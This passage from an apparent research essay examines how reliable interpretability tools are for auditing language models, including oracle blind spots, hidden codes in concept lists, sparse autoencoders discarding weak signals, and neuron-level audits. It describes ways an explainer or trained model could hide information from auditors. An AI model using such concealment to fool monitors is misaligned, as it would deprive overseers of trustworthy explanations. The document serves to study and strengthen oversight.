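This would make a blind spot easier to locate. If "leaf" is on the list but missing from the answer, the part that writes the answer has dropped it. If "leaf" is missing from both, it was lost earlier. If the answer mentions a leaf and nothing on the list is related to leaves, the part that writes the answer probably supplied the word from its own knowledge.

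A short list can still carry a code. If ten of 1,000 concepts may be active, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible lists, enough to carry 78 bits, while naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. If the parts that make and read the list are trained together, a concept that people have labelled "weather" could come to signal something else. The auditor would need to check the labels too, for example by training a new reader that has never adapted to the list. RECAP's fresh probes serve the same purpose, but someone fixes the meaning of each fact in advance.

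### Large explainers and small ones

Many text explainers are as large as the models they explain. The verbalizer and reconstructor of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues both start as copies of the target model, and the oracles above are Qwen3-8B with an adapter. Someone who could trace every step of such an explainer could do the same for the target and wouldn't need the explainer.

But an auditor rarely needs every step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that people always interpret a network at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on their goal. Bersia and Gaintseva found the layers behind one blind spot without fully explaining an eight-billion-parameter oracle. Ruling out every other blind spot would require far more precision.

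Tracing a prediction also takes more work in a larger model, because more neurons are involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold.

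The objection mostly disappears when the explainer is small. Suppose a selector gives every word in the dictionary a fixed score and keeps the words that score highly. It can't weigh the praise in a review against the complaints, so that decision can't be hidden inside it. It could still mislead in a cruder way, by keeping only words of praise so that an empty selection means "negative". But anyone could detect this from the list of scores, where "dreadful" would have a low one.

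A small selector is less capable. For example, it can't keep "not" in "not good" and drop it in "not until Tuesday". Small explainers also can't write free-form text, because that takes a language model.

### Tools that are themselves learned

Premise 6 of the regress argument also applies to mechanistic tools. One of the most widely used, the *sparse autoencoder*, is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. People or language models then label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and both the list and the labels could be wrong.

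Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a sparse autoencoder also has a theory built into it. Its design assumes that few features are active at once and that they combine by addition, and some versions also assume that a feature is rarely both weak and important. A hidden code could break that last assumption. In the leaky cat and dog classifier, the whole answer depended on a tiny difference between two scores. A tool that discards weak signals could discard such a code and leave the auditor with a clean-looking explanation.

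Work from late 2026 suggests that auditors may not always need the second network. A neuron in a language model computes one number for each token, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the model's internal state. Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single one seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

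Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for instance, adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the evangelist. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's effect on the output therefore explained its role better than the learned description did.

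Neurons are part of the network, so an auditor who studies them doesn't have to check whether a second model has copied the network correctly. But a large model has far too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so auditors still need learned tools. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the descriptions. Given a description, a separate judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron.

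This use of a judge is relatively safe, because the judge predicts something that anyone can measure by running the network. A false description that fools the judge leads to a wrong prediction. The test was fairly easy, though, because the alternatives were random passages, and a text about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from a text about Utah.

These studies covered ordinary language models, but their methods should carry over to an explainer that started as a copy of one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helps an auditor find hidden behaviour. An auditor could compare an oracle with its original model in the same way. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appear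 to hide it rather than remove it, much as the leaf oracle's training hid the leaf.

Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor may have to choose between neurons, which need no training, and a classifier that works better.

### Reliability in practice

Interpretability teams at two large AI developers have moved away from trying to trace whole models. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the Google DeepMind team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards research that could help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning,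 so people who read only what a model writes may miss more.

According to Lindsey, turning activations into text is proving practical, and Anthropic's production monitors build on tools that do this, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. That judgement fits the evidence on verbalizers and oracles. An alarming description can be worth following up even if half its details are wrong, because investigators can look for other evidence. They did this when descriptions that mentioned Russian led them to faulty training data. A reassuring description gives them nothing to follow up, and the oracles with blind spots were often confident in the wrong word.
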